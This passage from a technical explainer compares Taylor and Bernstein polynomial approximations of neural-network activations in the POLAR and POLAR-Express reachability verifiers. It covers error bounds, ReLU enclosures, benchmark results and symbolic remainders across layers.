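The middle term is the measured gap. Since $z$ is at most half a segment from $c_i$, the activation changes by at most $L(b-a)/(2m)$ between them. The same bound holds for the polynomial, so the total allowance is $L(b-a)/m$.

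The half for the polynomial relies on a special property of Bernstein polynomials, which is that they never have a larger Lipschitz constant than the original function. The slope of $p$ is

$$p'(z) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{\sigma(z_{i+1})-\sigma(z_i)}{(b-a)/k}\binom{k-1}{i}t^i(1-t)^{k-1-i},$$

where $z_0, \dots, z_k$ are the sample points. Each fraction is the average slope of $\sigma$ between two neighbouring samples, so it cannot exceed $L$ in size. The slope of $p$ is a weighted average of these fractions and cannot exceed $L$ either. Taylor polynomials lack this property. The Taylor cubic of tanh at zero is $z - z^3/3$, whose slope at $z=2$ is $-3$, although the slope of tanh always lies between 0 and 1.

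The constant $L$ is $1/4$ for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh, and it is smaller if the range lies away from zero. For a sigmoid neuron with inputs in $[2,4]$, the steepest slope is $0.105$, and using this instead of $1/4$ cuts the allowance by more than half. As the number of segments grows, the allowance tends to zero and the bound approaches the true maximum error. A tolerance of $0.001$ on $[-1,1]$ requires 500 segments for the sigmoid and 2,000 for tanh.

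ReachNN has to sample a grid over all the state variables, so the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables. A neuron's activation function has only one input, so the same procedure is practical for layer-by-layer propagation.

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) also samples the error of sigmoid and tanh approximations at evenly spaced points. It chooses the spacing to achieve a fixed precision, which is $0.001$ in the experiments. To do this, it bounds the slope of the difference between the function and its quadratic approximation, rather than bounding the two separately. This often gives a smaller bound because the two slopes tend to have the same sign.

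This idea would halve POLAR's allowance. The sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so by the slope formula above, their Bernstein polynomials don't either. The slopes of the function and its polynomial both lie between 0 and $L$, so they differ by at most $L$, and an allowance of $L(b-a)/(2m)$ is enough.

### Narrow and wide ranges

With 100 segments on $[-1,1]$, the allowance for the sigmoid is $0.25 \cdot 2/100 = 0.005$. That is nearly as large as the whole Lagrange bound of $0.0053$ for the Taylor cubic, before counting any actual error of the Bernstein polynomial. The following comparison uses order 3, 100 segments and the exact range of the fourth derivative:

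| Activation and range | Taylor, true error | Taylor, Lagrange bound | Bernstein, true error | Bernstein, sampled bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, $[-0.3, 0.3]$ | 0.000005 | 0.000024 | 0.00017 | 0.0017 |
| Sigmoid, $[-1, 1]$ | 0.0019 | 0.0053 | 0.0055 | 0.0105 |
| Tanh, $[-1, 1]$ | 0.095 | 0.17 | 0.062 | 0.082 |
| Sigmoid, $[-4, 4]$ | 0.82 | 1.36 | 0.107 | 0.127 |

Taylor polynomials tend to have tighter error bounds than Bernstein polynomials on small ranges because their bounds shrink much faster as the range narrows. Halving the range divides the factor $(z-c)^4$ in the Taylor bound by 16 but only halves the Bernstein bound's sampling allowance. More segments would reduce the allowance, but the true error of the Bernstein cubic on $[-0.3,0.3]$ is already seven times the Lagrange bound. Raising the order $k$ is also inefficient, because the error of a Bernstein polynomial for a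 smooth function falls only in proportion to $1/k$.

The Taylor polynomial is inaccurate on wide ranges because it uses only the activation function's value and derivatives at the centre. Raising the order can increase the error. At $z = 4$, the Taylor polynomials of the sigmoid at zero are off by $0.52$ at order 1, $0.82$ at order 3, $1.32$ at order 5 and $2.14$ at order 7.

Xie and Alanwar explain this with complex numbers. A Taylor series converges only inside a circle around its centre that extends to the function's nearest singularity in the complex plane. The sigmoid is smooth for all real inputs, but its denominator $1+e^{-z}$ is zero at $z = \pm i\pi$. A series centred at zero therefore diverges for inputs further than $\pi$ from zero, and raising the degree does not fix this. For a series centred at $c$, the limit is $\sqrt{c^2+\pi^2}$, so it is strictest for neurons whose input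 range is centred at zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. For tanh centred at zero, the limit is $\pi/2$.

Xie and Alanwar replace the Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function over the whole interval, and prove that these have no such limit on the interval's width. The width they can cover grows linearly with the degree. Bernstein polynomials also converge on an interval of any length, but slowly. On $[-1,1]$ the best possible cubic for the sigmoid has an error of only about $0.0001$, so both of POLAR's candidates leave considerable room for improvement.

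Huang and colleagues changed their view of the two forms. In an early draft of POLAR, submitted to a machine-learning conference, they used Bernstein polynomials for every activation and stated that these are always more accurate than Taylor expansions of the same order. The sigmoid on $[-1,1]$ is a counterexample, since the true error there is $0.0055$ for the cubic Bernstein polynomial and $0.0019$ for the cubic Taylor polynomial.

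The draft supports its choice with a small sigmoid network that has two hidden layers of two neurons each. At order 2, Taylor polynomials gave remainders of about $10^{23}$ in the first hidden layer, while Bernstein polynomials gave a remainder of $\pm 0.132$ for the final output. The huge Taylor remainders reflect how the remainder was evaluated more than the polynomial itself. The sigmoid's third derivative never exceeds $1/8$ in absolute value, so on a range of half-width $w$ a sharp Lagrange bound is at most $w^3/48$. For this to reach $10^{23}$, $w$ would have to exceed $10^8$, but the weights and inputs in the example are single-digit numbers.

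### When a tighter approximation gives a looser result

Composition also scales the inherited remainder by roughly the polynomial's slope, so a polynomial with a smaller approximation error but a steeper slope can produce a larger total remainder.

Suppose that $(p_1, I_1)$ and $(p_2, I_2)$ are Taylor models of the same function and $I_1$ is narrower than $I_2$. If we substitute the same Taylor model $(q, J)$ into both, does the first result still have the narrower remainder? Wang and colleagues call this question the accuracy preservation problem. With Taylor-model arithmetic, the first remainder is not always narrower.

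Their example uses two cubics for the sigmoid:

$$p_1(x) = 0.5 + 0.25x - 0.02083x^3, \qquad I_1 = [-0.0000793,\ 0.000192],$$
$$p_2(x) = 0.5 + 0.24855x - 0.004583x^3, \qquad I_2 = [-0.000242,\ 0.000242].$$

The first is the Taylor polynomial at zero, and the second matches the order-3 Bernstein polynomial on $[-0.3, 0.3]$. The Bernstein polynomial's true error on that interval is about $0.000166$, so the sampled bound would be $0.000242$ with about 2,000 segments. The Taylor remainder is a little over half as wide as the Bernstein remainder.

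The neuron's input is the Taylor model $q(y) = 0.1y - 0.1y^2$ with $J = [-0.1, 0.1]$ and $y$ in $[-1,1]$. Let $e$ be the unknown error in $J$. The linear term of each cubic multiplies $e$ by $0.25$ or $0.24855$. The cubic term needs the expansion

$$(q+e)^3 = q^3 + 3q^2e + 3qe^2 + e^3.$$

Interval arithmetic puts $q$ in $[-0.2, 0.1]$, so the three terms that contain $e$ add up to at most $[-0.019, 0.016]$. The polynomial $q^3$ has degree 6, and truncation at order 3 moves its higher terms into the remainder. The contributions are:

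| Contribution to the remainder | Taylor cubic $p_1$ | Bernstein cubic $p_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear term times $e$ | $\pm 0.02500$ | $\pm 0.02486$ |
| Cubic term, parts with $e$ | $[-0.00033, 0.00040]$ | $[-0.00007, 0.00009]$ |
| Truncation | $[-0.00006, 0.00015]$ | $[-0.00001, 0.00003]$ |
| Approximation error | $[-0.00008, 0.00019]$ | $\pm 0.00024$ |
| Total by hand | $[-0.0255, 0.0257]$ | $[-0.0252, 0.0252]$ |
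| Total printed by Wang and colleagues | $[-0.0466, 0.0477]$ | $[-0.0253, 0.0253]$ |

The hand calculation agrees with the printed result for the Bernstein cubic, but for the Taylor cubic it gives a remainder little more than half as wide as the printed one. The Bernstein remainder is still narrower than the Taylor remainder, but by less than 2% instead of 46%. Wang and colleagues print no intermediate steps, so it is unclear why their Taylor remainder is wider.

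A large difference is not possible here with accurate arithmetic. At $y=0$ the neuron's input can be anywhere in $[-0.1, 0.1]$, so the true output can be anywhere in $0.5 \pm 0.02498$. Every valid Taylor model must cover that interval at $y=0$, so no remainder can be narrower than $\pm 0.02498$. Both hand-calculated remainders are within 3% of this minimum.

The effect is clearer with a wider range and a larger inherited error. Take the sigmoid on $[-1,1]$ with the two order-3 cubics from before, whose approximation errors are $\pm 0.0053$ for Taylor and $\pm 0.0105$ for Bernstein. Let the neuron's input be $(1-r)y \pm r$, so that it always fills the range while the share of inherited error $r$ varies:

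| Inherited error $r$ | Composed remainder, Taylor | Composed remainder, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $\pm 0.0084$ | $\pm 0.0129$ |
| 0.1 | $\pm 0.0360$ | $\pm 0.0351$ |
| 0.3 | $\pm 0.0940$ | $\pm 0.0838$ |

When the inherited error is small, the polynomial with the smaller approximation error gives the narrower remainder. At $r = 0.1$ the two remainders are almost equal, and at $r = 0.3$ the Bernstein remainder is 11% narrower, although its approximation error is twice as large. The advantage comes from its flatter linear term and its much smaller cubic coefficient, which matters because the cubic contribution cannot offset the linear one in interval arithmetic.

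The problem arises only when the polynomials differ. For a single polynomial, a tighter error bound can never make the composed remainder wider. Xie and Alanwar therefore compute several valid error bounds at every activation and keep the tightest. They can choose the bound before composition, whereas the choice between a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial has to wait until afterwards.

### The selection rule and its limits

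For a neuron with a smooth activation, POLAR-Express constructs both polynomials, substitutes the neuron's Taylor model into each, and keeps the result with the smaller remainder. Both results are correct enclosures, so the choice affects only tightness. When a ReLU neuron's input range includes zero, where ReLU is not differentiable, no Taylor polynomial is available, and POLAR-Express uses a special Bernstein bound.

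The rule requires additional computation for sampling and for a second composition. Sampling adds little, even for the quadrotor controller, whose three hidden layers contain 192 sigmoid neurons. With 100 segments per neuron, it takes 19,200 comparisons of two one-variable functions in each control step. The second composition adds more, roughly doubling the work at the activation step if the two compositions are done separately. A program could avoid most of this extra work by computing the powers of the neuron's Taylor model once and combining them with both sets of coefficients.

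The rule is also greedy, meaning it makes the best choice at each neuron without considering later layers. Checking every combination is infeasible, since 192 neurons with two options each give $2^{192}$ combinations. The next affine step multiplies either candidate's remainder by the same weights, so a smaller remainder is still an advantage there. However, the comparison ignores the polynomials, which also affect later layers.

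The earlier example $s(x) + s(-x)$, whose output is always 1, illustrates the risk. If one neuron uses the Taylor cubic and the other the Bernstein cubic for $[-1,1]$, the terms in $x$ no longer cancel and the output polynomial is

$$1 + 0.0148x - 0.0167x^3,$$

which contains a dependence on $x$ that the real network does not have. The rule would choose Taylor for both neurons in this case because they inherit no error. In a deeper network, neurons with similar inputs can inherit different errors and end up with different kinds of polynomial.

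Truncation is another difficulty in using Bernstein polynomials with Taylor-model arithmetic. Dropping the highest term of a Taylor polynomial leaves the Taylor polynomial of the next lower order. A Bernstein polynomial of lower order has different coefficients throughout, so truncating a higher-order one gives a poorer approximation. Huang and colleagues blamed this mismatch for the one failure in their draft's comparison, a two-variable system with a sigmoid controller on which POLAR returned "unknown" while Verisig 2.0 and an improved version of ReachNN succeeded. POLAR-Express later verified the sigmoid version of that benchmark in about half a second. It used the selection rule, but Wang and colleagues also tuned the settings for each benchmark, so the result does not isolate the rule's effect.

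## Bounding ReLU with Bernstein polynomials

ReLU is linear on each side of a kink at zero. A polynomial can represent either linear piece exactly, so a ReLU neuron needs an approximation only if its input range $[a,b]$ extends to both sides of the kink.

### Three cases

POLAR-Express picks the Taylor model of the activation according to the signs of $a$ and $b$:

- If $a \ge 0$, the neuron is always active and its output equals its input. The Taylor model is $(z, [0,0])$.
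- If $b \le 0$, the neuron is always inactive and its output is zero. The Taylor model is $(0, [0,0])$.
- If $a < 0 < b$, the range crosses zero. The Taylor model consists of a shifted Bernstein polynomial and a nonzero remainder.

An active neuron passes on its Taylor model unchanged, including any error from earlier layers, while an inactive neuron replaces the model with zero, which removes that error. Sigmoid neurons always add some approximation error. If no neuron's input range crosses zero in a ReLU network, the network is an affine function on that set of states, and the only loss comes from handling the remainders in the affine steps.

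The tool chooses the case from the computed range, which can be wider than the true one. Suppose a neuron's true input range is $[0.02, 1]$ but interval evaluation gives $[-0.05, 1.03]$. The tool then treats an active neuron as a crossing one and, with a polynomial of order 2, adds a remainder of about $\pm 0.023$. The remainder is small because zero lies close to one end of the computed range.

### Why the largest gap is at zero

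For a crossing neuron, let $p$ be the Bernstein polynomial of ReLU on $[a,b]$. The enclosure depends on two facts about the difference between $p$ and ReLU.

The gap is never negative because ReLU is convex, meaning that a line segment between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The value $p(z)$ is a weighted average of ReLU's values at the sample points, and the average of the sample points with the same weights is $z$. By Jensen's inequality, the weighted average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the weighted average of the points, so $p(z) \ge \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$.

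The gap also increases until $z = 0$ and decreases afterwards, though it may be level in places. The slope of a Bernstein polynomial stays within the range of the original function's slopes, so the slope of $p$ is between 0 and 1. To the left of zero, ReLU is zero and the gap is $p(z)$, which cannot fall. To the right, the gap is $p(z) - z$, which cannot rise. Wang and colleagues get the same slope bounds from the fact that the Bernstein polynomial of a convex function is also convex. The slope of $p$ therefore never decreases between $a$, where it is at least 0, and $b$, where it is at most 1.

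The largest gap is therefore at zero, where it equals $p(0)$ because $\mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 0$. For all $z$ in the range,

$$0 \le p(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le p(0).$$

Moving the polynomial down by half of $p(0)$ centres the error and gives the Taylor model that POLAR-Express uses:

$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}p(0),\ \ \left[-\tfrac{1}{2}p(0),\ \tfrac{1}{2}p(0)\right]\right).$$

No narrower remainder is possible for this polynomial, because the gap is zero at both ends of the range and reaches $p(0)$ in between.

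Centring does not change the set of enclosed points, but it helps keep the remainder small in later multiplications. If $p(0) = 0.25$, the uncentred remainder is $[-0.25, 0]$, and multiplying it by a quantity in $[-1, 1]$ gives $[-0.25, 0.25]$. The same multiplication leaves the centred remainder at $[-0.125, 0.125]$.

### The enclosure on $[-1,1]$

At order 2, the sample points are $-1$, $0$ and $1$, where ReLU has the values 0, 0 and 1. Only the last point contributes, so $p(z) = (z+1)^2/4$ and $p(0) = 1/4$. The Taylor model is

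$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{2}z + \tfrac{1}{4}z^2 \ \pm\ \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

At $z = -1$, the Taylor model allows outputs from $-0.25$ to 0, although ReLU is never negative. A Taylor model uses the same remainder interval for every input, so it cannot also require the output to be at least zero.

| Order $k$ | Bernstein polynomial | $p(0)$ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(z+1)/2$ | $1/2$ | $\pm 0.25$ |
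| 2 | $(z+1)^2/4$ | $1/4$ | $\pm 0.125$ |
| 3 | $(z+1)^2/4$ | $1/4$ | $\pm 0.125$ |
| 4 | $(z+1)^3(3-z)/16$ | $3/16$ | $\pm 0.094$ |
| 16 | degree 16 | $0.098$ | $\pm 0.049$ |
| 100 | degree 100 | $0.040$ | $\pm 0.020$ |

On any range centred at zero, order 3 gives the same polynomial as order 2, and each later odd order repeats the even order before it. On other ranges, the pattern depends on where the sample points fall. On $[-1,2]$, going from order 2 to order 3 reduces $p(0)$ from 0.44 to 0.30, because a sample point then lies on the kink. Order 4 does not reduce it further. Wang and colleagues cite a result that the Bernstein polynomials of a convex function never rise as the order increases, so a higher order never widens the gap.

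The coin tosses behind the Bernstein weights also explain the slow decrease. On $[-1,1]$, $p(0)$ is the average of $\max(0, X)$, where $X = 2H/k - 1$ and $H$ is the number of heads in $k$ tosses of a fair coin. For large $k$, $X$ is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{k}$. The positive part of such a variable averages $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so

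$$p(0) \approx \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Halving the error therefore takes about four times the order. For a general crossing range, the same argument gives $0.4\sqrt{|a|\,b/k}$.

The best quadratic approximation of ReLU on $[-1,1]$ is $\tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{2}z + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2$, whose error of $\pm 1/16$ is half that of the Bernstein enclosure. But its slope reaches $1.5$ at $z=1$, so it can amplify inherited errors, while the slope of the Bernstein polynomial stays at or below 1. For an input of $(1-r)y \pm r$ with $y$ in $[-1,1]$, the Bernstein polynomial gives the narrower composed remainder once the inherited error $r$ exceeds roughly $0.14$. The sigmoid showed the same trade-off between approximation error and slope.

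### Order 1 and the parallelogram of zonotope verifiers

At order 1, the Bernstein polynomial is the straight line from $(a, 0)$ to $(b, b)$, with slope $\lambda = b/(b-a)$. Subtracting $p(0) = |a|\,b/(b-a)$ gives the parallel line $\lambda z$, which passes through the kink. The graph of ReLU lies between these two lines, which form a parallelogram with the vertical lines at $a$ and $b$.

DeepZ uses this same parallelogram for ReLU. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, presents DeepZ as a system for certifying that small input changes do not alter a network's answer. DeepZ represents sets as zonotopes, the shapes that linear expressions trace out when each of their variables ranges over an interval. It stores the error of a crossing neuron as a new variable in those expressions, whereas POLAR's loop adds it to the remainder.

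Among all parallelograms that contain the graph and have vertical sides at $a$ and $b$, this one has the smallest area. For a slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the strip above the line $\lambda z$ must be at least $\lambda|a|$ high to include the left end of the graph and at least $(1-\lambda)b$ high to include the right end. The required height is the larger of the two, which is smallest when they are equal, at $\lambda = b/(b-a)$.

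On $[-1,1]$ the parallelogram has area 1. The tightest convex region around the graph is the triangle with corners $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which has area $1/2$. The order-2 Bernstein enclosure also has area $1/2$, but it is a curved strip, which no zonotope can represent. The gain from order 1 to order 2 is substantial, and the gains from higher orders are much smaller.

### Narrower ranges and fewer crossing neurons

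Multiplying ReLU's input $z$ by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so shrinking the input range around the kink to half its size also halves $p(0)$. Splitting a range can also remove the kink from some of the pieces. If $[-1,1]$ is divided into three equal parts, only the middle part crosses zero, and its $p(0)$ at order 2 is $1/12$ instead of $1/4$. Reaching that accuracy on the undivided range would require order 24.

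A verifier splits the initial set rather than each neuron's input range, so the splits do not line up with every neuron's kink at zero. Smaller initial sets still tend to narrow every neuron's input range and to make some neurons whose range crossed zero always active or always inactive.

POLAR used this approach in the 2022 ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition in which developers run their own verification tools on common problems. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) lists separate orders for POLAR's Bernstein polynomials and Taylor models. The Bernstein order was 2 for every ReLU controller, while the Taylor model orders ranged from 3 to 7.

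The most demanding of these ReLU problems was a cart on a spring, where the controller stabilises the cart by rotating a weight inside it. The controller has three hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons. The four state variables start in a box 0.1 wide in each direction, and the task is to prove that they all stay between $-2$ and 2 for 20 seconds. POLAR's developers split the box into $3\times3\times2\times2 = 36$ pieces and kept the Bernstein order at 2. The proof took 502 seconds, about 14 seconds per piece. The splitting compensated for POLAR's approximation error, since CORA proved the same property in 11 seconds without splitting the box.

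POLAR needed no splitting to verify two smaller controllers for the same cart. It took 0.39 seconds for the one with sigmoid hidden layers and 0.14 seconds for the one with ReLU hidden layers and a tanh output. Both tasks were much easier than the first, with 20 neurons per layer, a five-second limit and an initial box only 0.02 to 0.03 wide. The results suggest that ReLU layers are no harder for POLAR than sigmoid layers when the initial set is small.

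### Gains over the sampled bound

For ReLU on $[-1,1]$ at order 2, POLAR's general sampled bound with 100 segments has a largest measured gap of 0.245 and a Lipschitz allowance of 0.02. These add up to a remainder of $\pm 0.265$, more than twice as wide as the special enclosure's $\pm 0.125$.

This difference would remain even with unlimited samples. The general bound would only fall to $\pm 0.25$, because it allows for errors on both sides of the polynomial, although the errors for a convex function are all on one side.

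The general bound also loses accuracy for a neuron that is always active. The Bernstein polynomial of a straight line is the line itself, so every measured gap is zero, but the method still adds the allowance. Treating this case separately gives the exact result without sampling.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on Benchmark 5, a system with three state variables that must reach a target box within ten control steps. The controller has three hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons. With the same settings, POLAR took 7.1 seconds and POLAR-Express took 1.8 seconds. Their plot shows tighter reachable sets for POLAR-Express, but they don't quantify the difference.

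Multithreading does not explain the speedup. In the main results for this network, POLAR-Express took 1.8 seconds on the controller with one thread and 2.4 seconds with 12, because of the overhead of managing the threads. It is less clear how much of the speedup comes from omitting the samples. The initial box is only 0.02 wide in each direction, so many neurons may not cross zero, and for these the new method also avoids composing polynomials. The factor of about four comes from a single network and could be quite different for a controller in which most neurons cross zero.

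In this comparison, "POLAR" refers to the tool with the sampled bound. Wang and colleagues count the special ReLU enclosure as one of the new contributions of POLAR-Express. Both tools share a code repository, so anyone comparing another tool with "POLAR" on ReLU networks needs to check which version was used.

### Other activation functions

Any convex function lies on one side of its Bernstein polynomial. The proof that the error is largest at zero also requires ReLU to have a single kink there and be linear on either side.

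Leaky ReLU, which replaces the zero part of ReLU with a line of small positive slope $\alpha$, satisfies both conditions. It equals $\alpha z + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and Bernstein polynomials reproduce the linear term exactly, so its gap is $1-\alpha$ times that of ReLU. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, is smooth and convex, so its Bernstein polynomial also lies on or above it, but a program has to find or bound the largest gap another way, such as by sampling.

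For a concave function, the Bernstein polynomial instead lies on or below the function. The sigmoid and tanh are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones, so the one-sided bound holds for them only if the neuron's range does not cross zero. Wang and colleagues mention the general convex and concave case but work out the special enclosure only for ReLU.

GELU, a smooth activation common in language models, is convex only for inputs between $-\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}$, so the argument fails when a neuron's input range includes both convex and concave parts. It also fails for a ReLU clipped at an upper limit when the range contains both kinks, because the first is convex and the second is concave. Both cases require the general bound.

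## Symbolic remainders across layers

A good choice of polynomial limits the new error that each activation function adds, but it does little to keep later layers from enlarging the errors already in the remainders. POLAR limits this growth with symbolic remainders. It stores each error interval with the matrices that later layers apply to it, and computes the resulting interval only when needed.

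### The wrapping effect in numbers

Suppose two errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ each range over $[-1,1]$, so that the pair can lie anywhere in a square. Apply two linear maps in turn:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}A_1.$$

The first map turns the pair into $(e_1+e_2,\ e_1-e_2)$. It maps the square to a diamond with corners at $(\pm 2, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 2)$. Interval arithmetic can only store a box, so it encloses the diamond in $[-2,2]^2$, which has twice the area. Applying $A_2$ to this larger square gives $[-2,2]^2$ again.

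However, $A_2A_1$ is the identity matrix, so the true result is the original square $[-1,1]^2$. Together, the two boxing steps have doubled the length of every side. If the pair of maps is applied ten times, the true set is still the original square, but the sides of the box are 1,024 times too long.

This is the wrapping effect. In *On Taylor Model Based Integration of ODEs*, Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov identify it and the dependency problem as sources of overestimation in interval computations.

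For a box centred at zero with half-widths $r$, the tightest box around its image under a matrix $A$ has half-widths $|A|r$, where $|A|$ is the matrix of absolute values of the entries of $A$. Applying $A_1$ and then $A_2$, with boxing after each, gives half-widths $|A_2||A_1|r$, whereas multiplying the matrices first and boxing once gives $|A_2A_1|r$. By the triangle inequality, the second is never larger. The two are equal if no terms cancel in the matrix product, for instance when all the entries are positive.

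The weights of a neural network have mixed signs, so many terms can cancel when the weight matrices are multiplied together. The earlier estimate boxed the errors at every layer, and an early error grew by a factor of about 33 across three sigmoid layers with 64 neurons each and weights of average size 0.2. If the weights are independent and normally distributed around zero, multiplying the three matrices before boxing reduces the factor to about 0.8, so the error shrinks slightly. Trained weights are not random, and this calculation ignores the nonlinear terms, but it shows how much of the growth can come from boxing alone.

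For a chain of linear maps $A_1, \dots, A_m$, Wang and colleagues describe a simple remedy in which the original box is kept and the product $A_m\cdots A_1$ is applied to it once at the end. A network also has an activation function between consecutive matrices, so POLAR must first separate out the linear part of each layer.

### Splitting the activation polynomial

Layer $i$ receives the Taylor model $(p_i, I_i)$ and has weights $W_i$ and biases $B_i$. Each neuron has an activation polynomial in one variable. The diagonal matrix $Q_i$ contains the linear coefficients of these polynomials, and $p^R_i$ contains their constants and terms of degree 2 and above. For a sigmoid neuron with the cubic $0.5 + 0.25z - z^3/48$, the entry in $Q_i$ is $0.25$ and the part in $p^R_i$ is $0.5 - z^3/48$.

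With $I_{\sigma,i}$ for the approximation errors of the activations, the layer's output is

$$Q_iW_ip_i + Q_iB_i + Q_iW_iI_i + p^R_i\big(W_i(p_i+I_i)+B_i\big) + I_{\sigma,i}.$$

The incoming error $I_i$ appears in two places. In $Q_iW_iI_i$ it passes through a linear map, so POLAR keeps the matrix $Q_iW_i$ and the interval vector $I_i$ as a pair. In $p^R_i$ it appears in squares, cubes and products with the polynomial, which no matrix can represent, so POLAR uses ordinary interval arithmetic there.

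A more thorough method could turn every error into an additional polynomial variable and keep the nonlinear terms as well as the linear ones, but this would take much more computation and memory. For an order-4 polynomial in six variables, adding one error variable for each of 64 neurons in a single layer raises the maximum number of terms from 210 to 1,150,626. Storing only the linear dependence on the errors takes one matrix per layer.

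How much error goes into the linear part depends on how the polynomial is written. For a sigmoid neuron with inputs in $[1,3]$, the Taylor cubic around 2 has slope $0.105$ at 2, but its linear coefficient is $0.343$ when it is expanded in powers of $z$. The quadratic and cubic terms offset the difference, but interval arithmetic does not preserve this cancellation. Writing the polynomial in powers of $z-2$ avoids the problem. The published formula uses powers of $z$, which is correct but can give looser bounds for neurons whose input range lies far from zero.

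### Two layers written out

The output of the first layer consists of a polynomial and a new interval vector, $q_1 + J_1$, and one stored pair:

$$\underbrace{Q_1W_1p_1 + Q_1B_1 + p^R_1\big(W_1(p_1+I_1)+B_1\big) + I_{\sigma,1}}_{q_1 + J_1} \;+\; Q_1W_1\,I_1.$$

Here $J_1$ contains the activation errors, the truncated terms and the effect of $I_1$ on the nonlinear terms. In the second layer, $J_1$ is an incoming error like any other, so its linear effect is also stored:

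$$\underbrace{Q_2W_2q_1 + Q_2B_2 + p^R_2\big(W_2(q_1+J_1+\overline{Q_1W_1I_1})+B_2\big) + I_{\sigma,2}}_{q_2 + J_2} \;+\; Q_2W_2\,J_1 \;+\; Q_2W_2Q_1W_1\,I_1.$$

The bar marks where POLAR evaluates the stored pair as an interval, which it uses only in the nonlinear terms. POLAR keeps the pair itself, whose matrix is now $Q_2W_2Q_1W_1$ instead of $Q_1W_1$.

A small example network has two inputs, a hidden layer of two tanh neurons with weights $A_1$, and a linear output layer with weights $A_2$. The input polynomials are set to zero to isolate the errors, and both input remainders are $\pm 0.1$.

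Each neuron's input then lies in $\pm 0.2$. The cubic Taylor polynomial of tanh is $z - z^3/3$, so $Q_1$ is the identity matrix. The cubic term contributes at most $0.0027$ and the approximation error at most $0.0002$, so $J_1$ is $\pm 0.0029$. At the output, $A_2A_1$ leaves the input error at $\pm 0.1$ and $A_2J_1$ adds $\pm 0.0029$, for a total of $\pm 0.1029$. Boxing after the hidden layer would give $\pm 0.2029$. The true output lies within $\pm 0.0997$.

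With input errors of $\pm 0.5$, the gain is smaller. The cubic term and the approximation error now add up to $\pm 0.504$, and symbolic remainders give $\pm 1.00$ instead of $\pm 1.50$. The true range is $\pm 0.46$. Most of the remaining excess comes from the nonlinear terms, which symbolic remainders do not reduce.

### The general sum and the two lists

Write $\Phi_i = Q_iW_i$ for the linear part of layer $i$. After layer $i$, the complete remainder is

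$$J_i + \Phi_iJ_{i-1} + \Phi_i\Phi_{i-1}J_{i-2} + \cdots + \Phi_i\cdots\Phi_2J_1 + \Phi_i\cdots\Phi_1I_1.$$

Each layer adds one interval vector of new errors, and the matrices multiplying that vector represent the linear transformations that later layers apply to those errors.

Huang and colleagues implement the sum with two lists, one for matrices and one for interval vectors. At each layer, the algorithm does the following:

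1. Use the current remainder, evaluated as an interval, to bound each neuron's input and to find the activation polynomials and their errors.
2. Compute the new polynomial $q_i$ and the new interval vector $J_i$.
3. Multiply every matrix in the first list by $\Phi_i$ from the left, then append $\Phi_i$ itself.
4. Multiply each stored interval vector by its matrix and add the results to $J_i$, which gives the interval remainder for the next layer.
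5. Append $J_i$ to the second list.

After three layers, the matrices $\Phi_3\Phi_2\Phi_1$, $\Phi_3\Phi_2$ and $\Phi_3$ multiply $I_1$, $J_1$ and $J_2$, respectively. The vector $J_3$ has no matrix until the fourth layer. After the last layer, the algorithm returns the final polynomial with a single interval for each output.

Adding the evaluated terms in step 4 causes no further loss for an individual neuron, because the interval vectors represent different errors and the method allows each to take its extreme value independently.

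If no neuron's input range crosses zero in a ReLU network, all the $J_i$ are zero and the sum reduces to $\Phi_{M+1}\cdots\Phi_1I_1$. Each output's interval is then the exact range that the input errors can produce. A neuron whose input range crosses zero adds an approximation error and, at order 2 or higher, usually nonlinear terms as well.

### Cost and limits

Layer $i$ requires updating $i-1$ stored matrices. A network with $M$ hidden layers therefore needs $M(M+1)/2$ matrix products, and the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. Without symbolic remainders, the running time grows linearly. The largest layer determines the maximum size of the matrices.

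The quadratic growth hardly matters for the controllers in these experiments. The quadrotor's network has three hidden layers, so it needs six products, which together take about 390,000 multiplications in each control step. One ordinary affine step between two hidden layers takes up to about 860,000, because it multiplies each of 4,096 weights by up to 210 polynomial coefficients. The order-4 polynomials have at most 210 terms because six of the quadrotor's twelve state variables start at exactly zero.

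The method evaluates the stored errors slightly earlier than necessary. In the two-layer formula, the bar covers only $Q_1W_1I_1$, so the method encloses the errors in a box before multiplying by $W_2$. With $A_1$ and $A_2$ as weights, this would double the input range of the second layer's neurons and multiply a cubic term's bound by eight. Multiplying the stored matrix by $W_2$ first would avoid this with little extra computation, because the next update uses that product anyway.

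A more serious loss occurs at the network's output, where the algorithm collapses the whole sum into one interval for each control input. The quadrotor's three control inputs all depend on the same errors from the state and the 192 hidden neurons, but the plant computation receives three separate intervals without the matrices that connect them.

The stored matrices connect the control input to the state's own error, but the collapse also loses this connection because it reduces the error in the control input to an interval. The remainder can therefore still grow from one control step to the next, as it did in the one-variable loop, even with symbolic remainders inside the network.

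### From differential equations to networks

Huang and colleagues adapted symbolic remainders from a solver for differential equations. Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2016), in *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems*, introduced a way to reduce the accumulation of overestimation in Taylor-model flowpipes. They also split large systems into smaller ones with uncertain inputs, and tested the two methods together on systems with 7 to 30 dimensions. A solver covers a long time span in many short steps and composes the map for each step with the previous ones, just as a network composes its layers.

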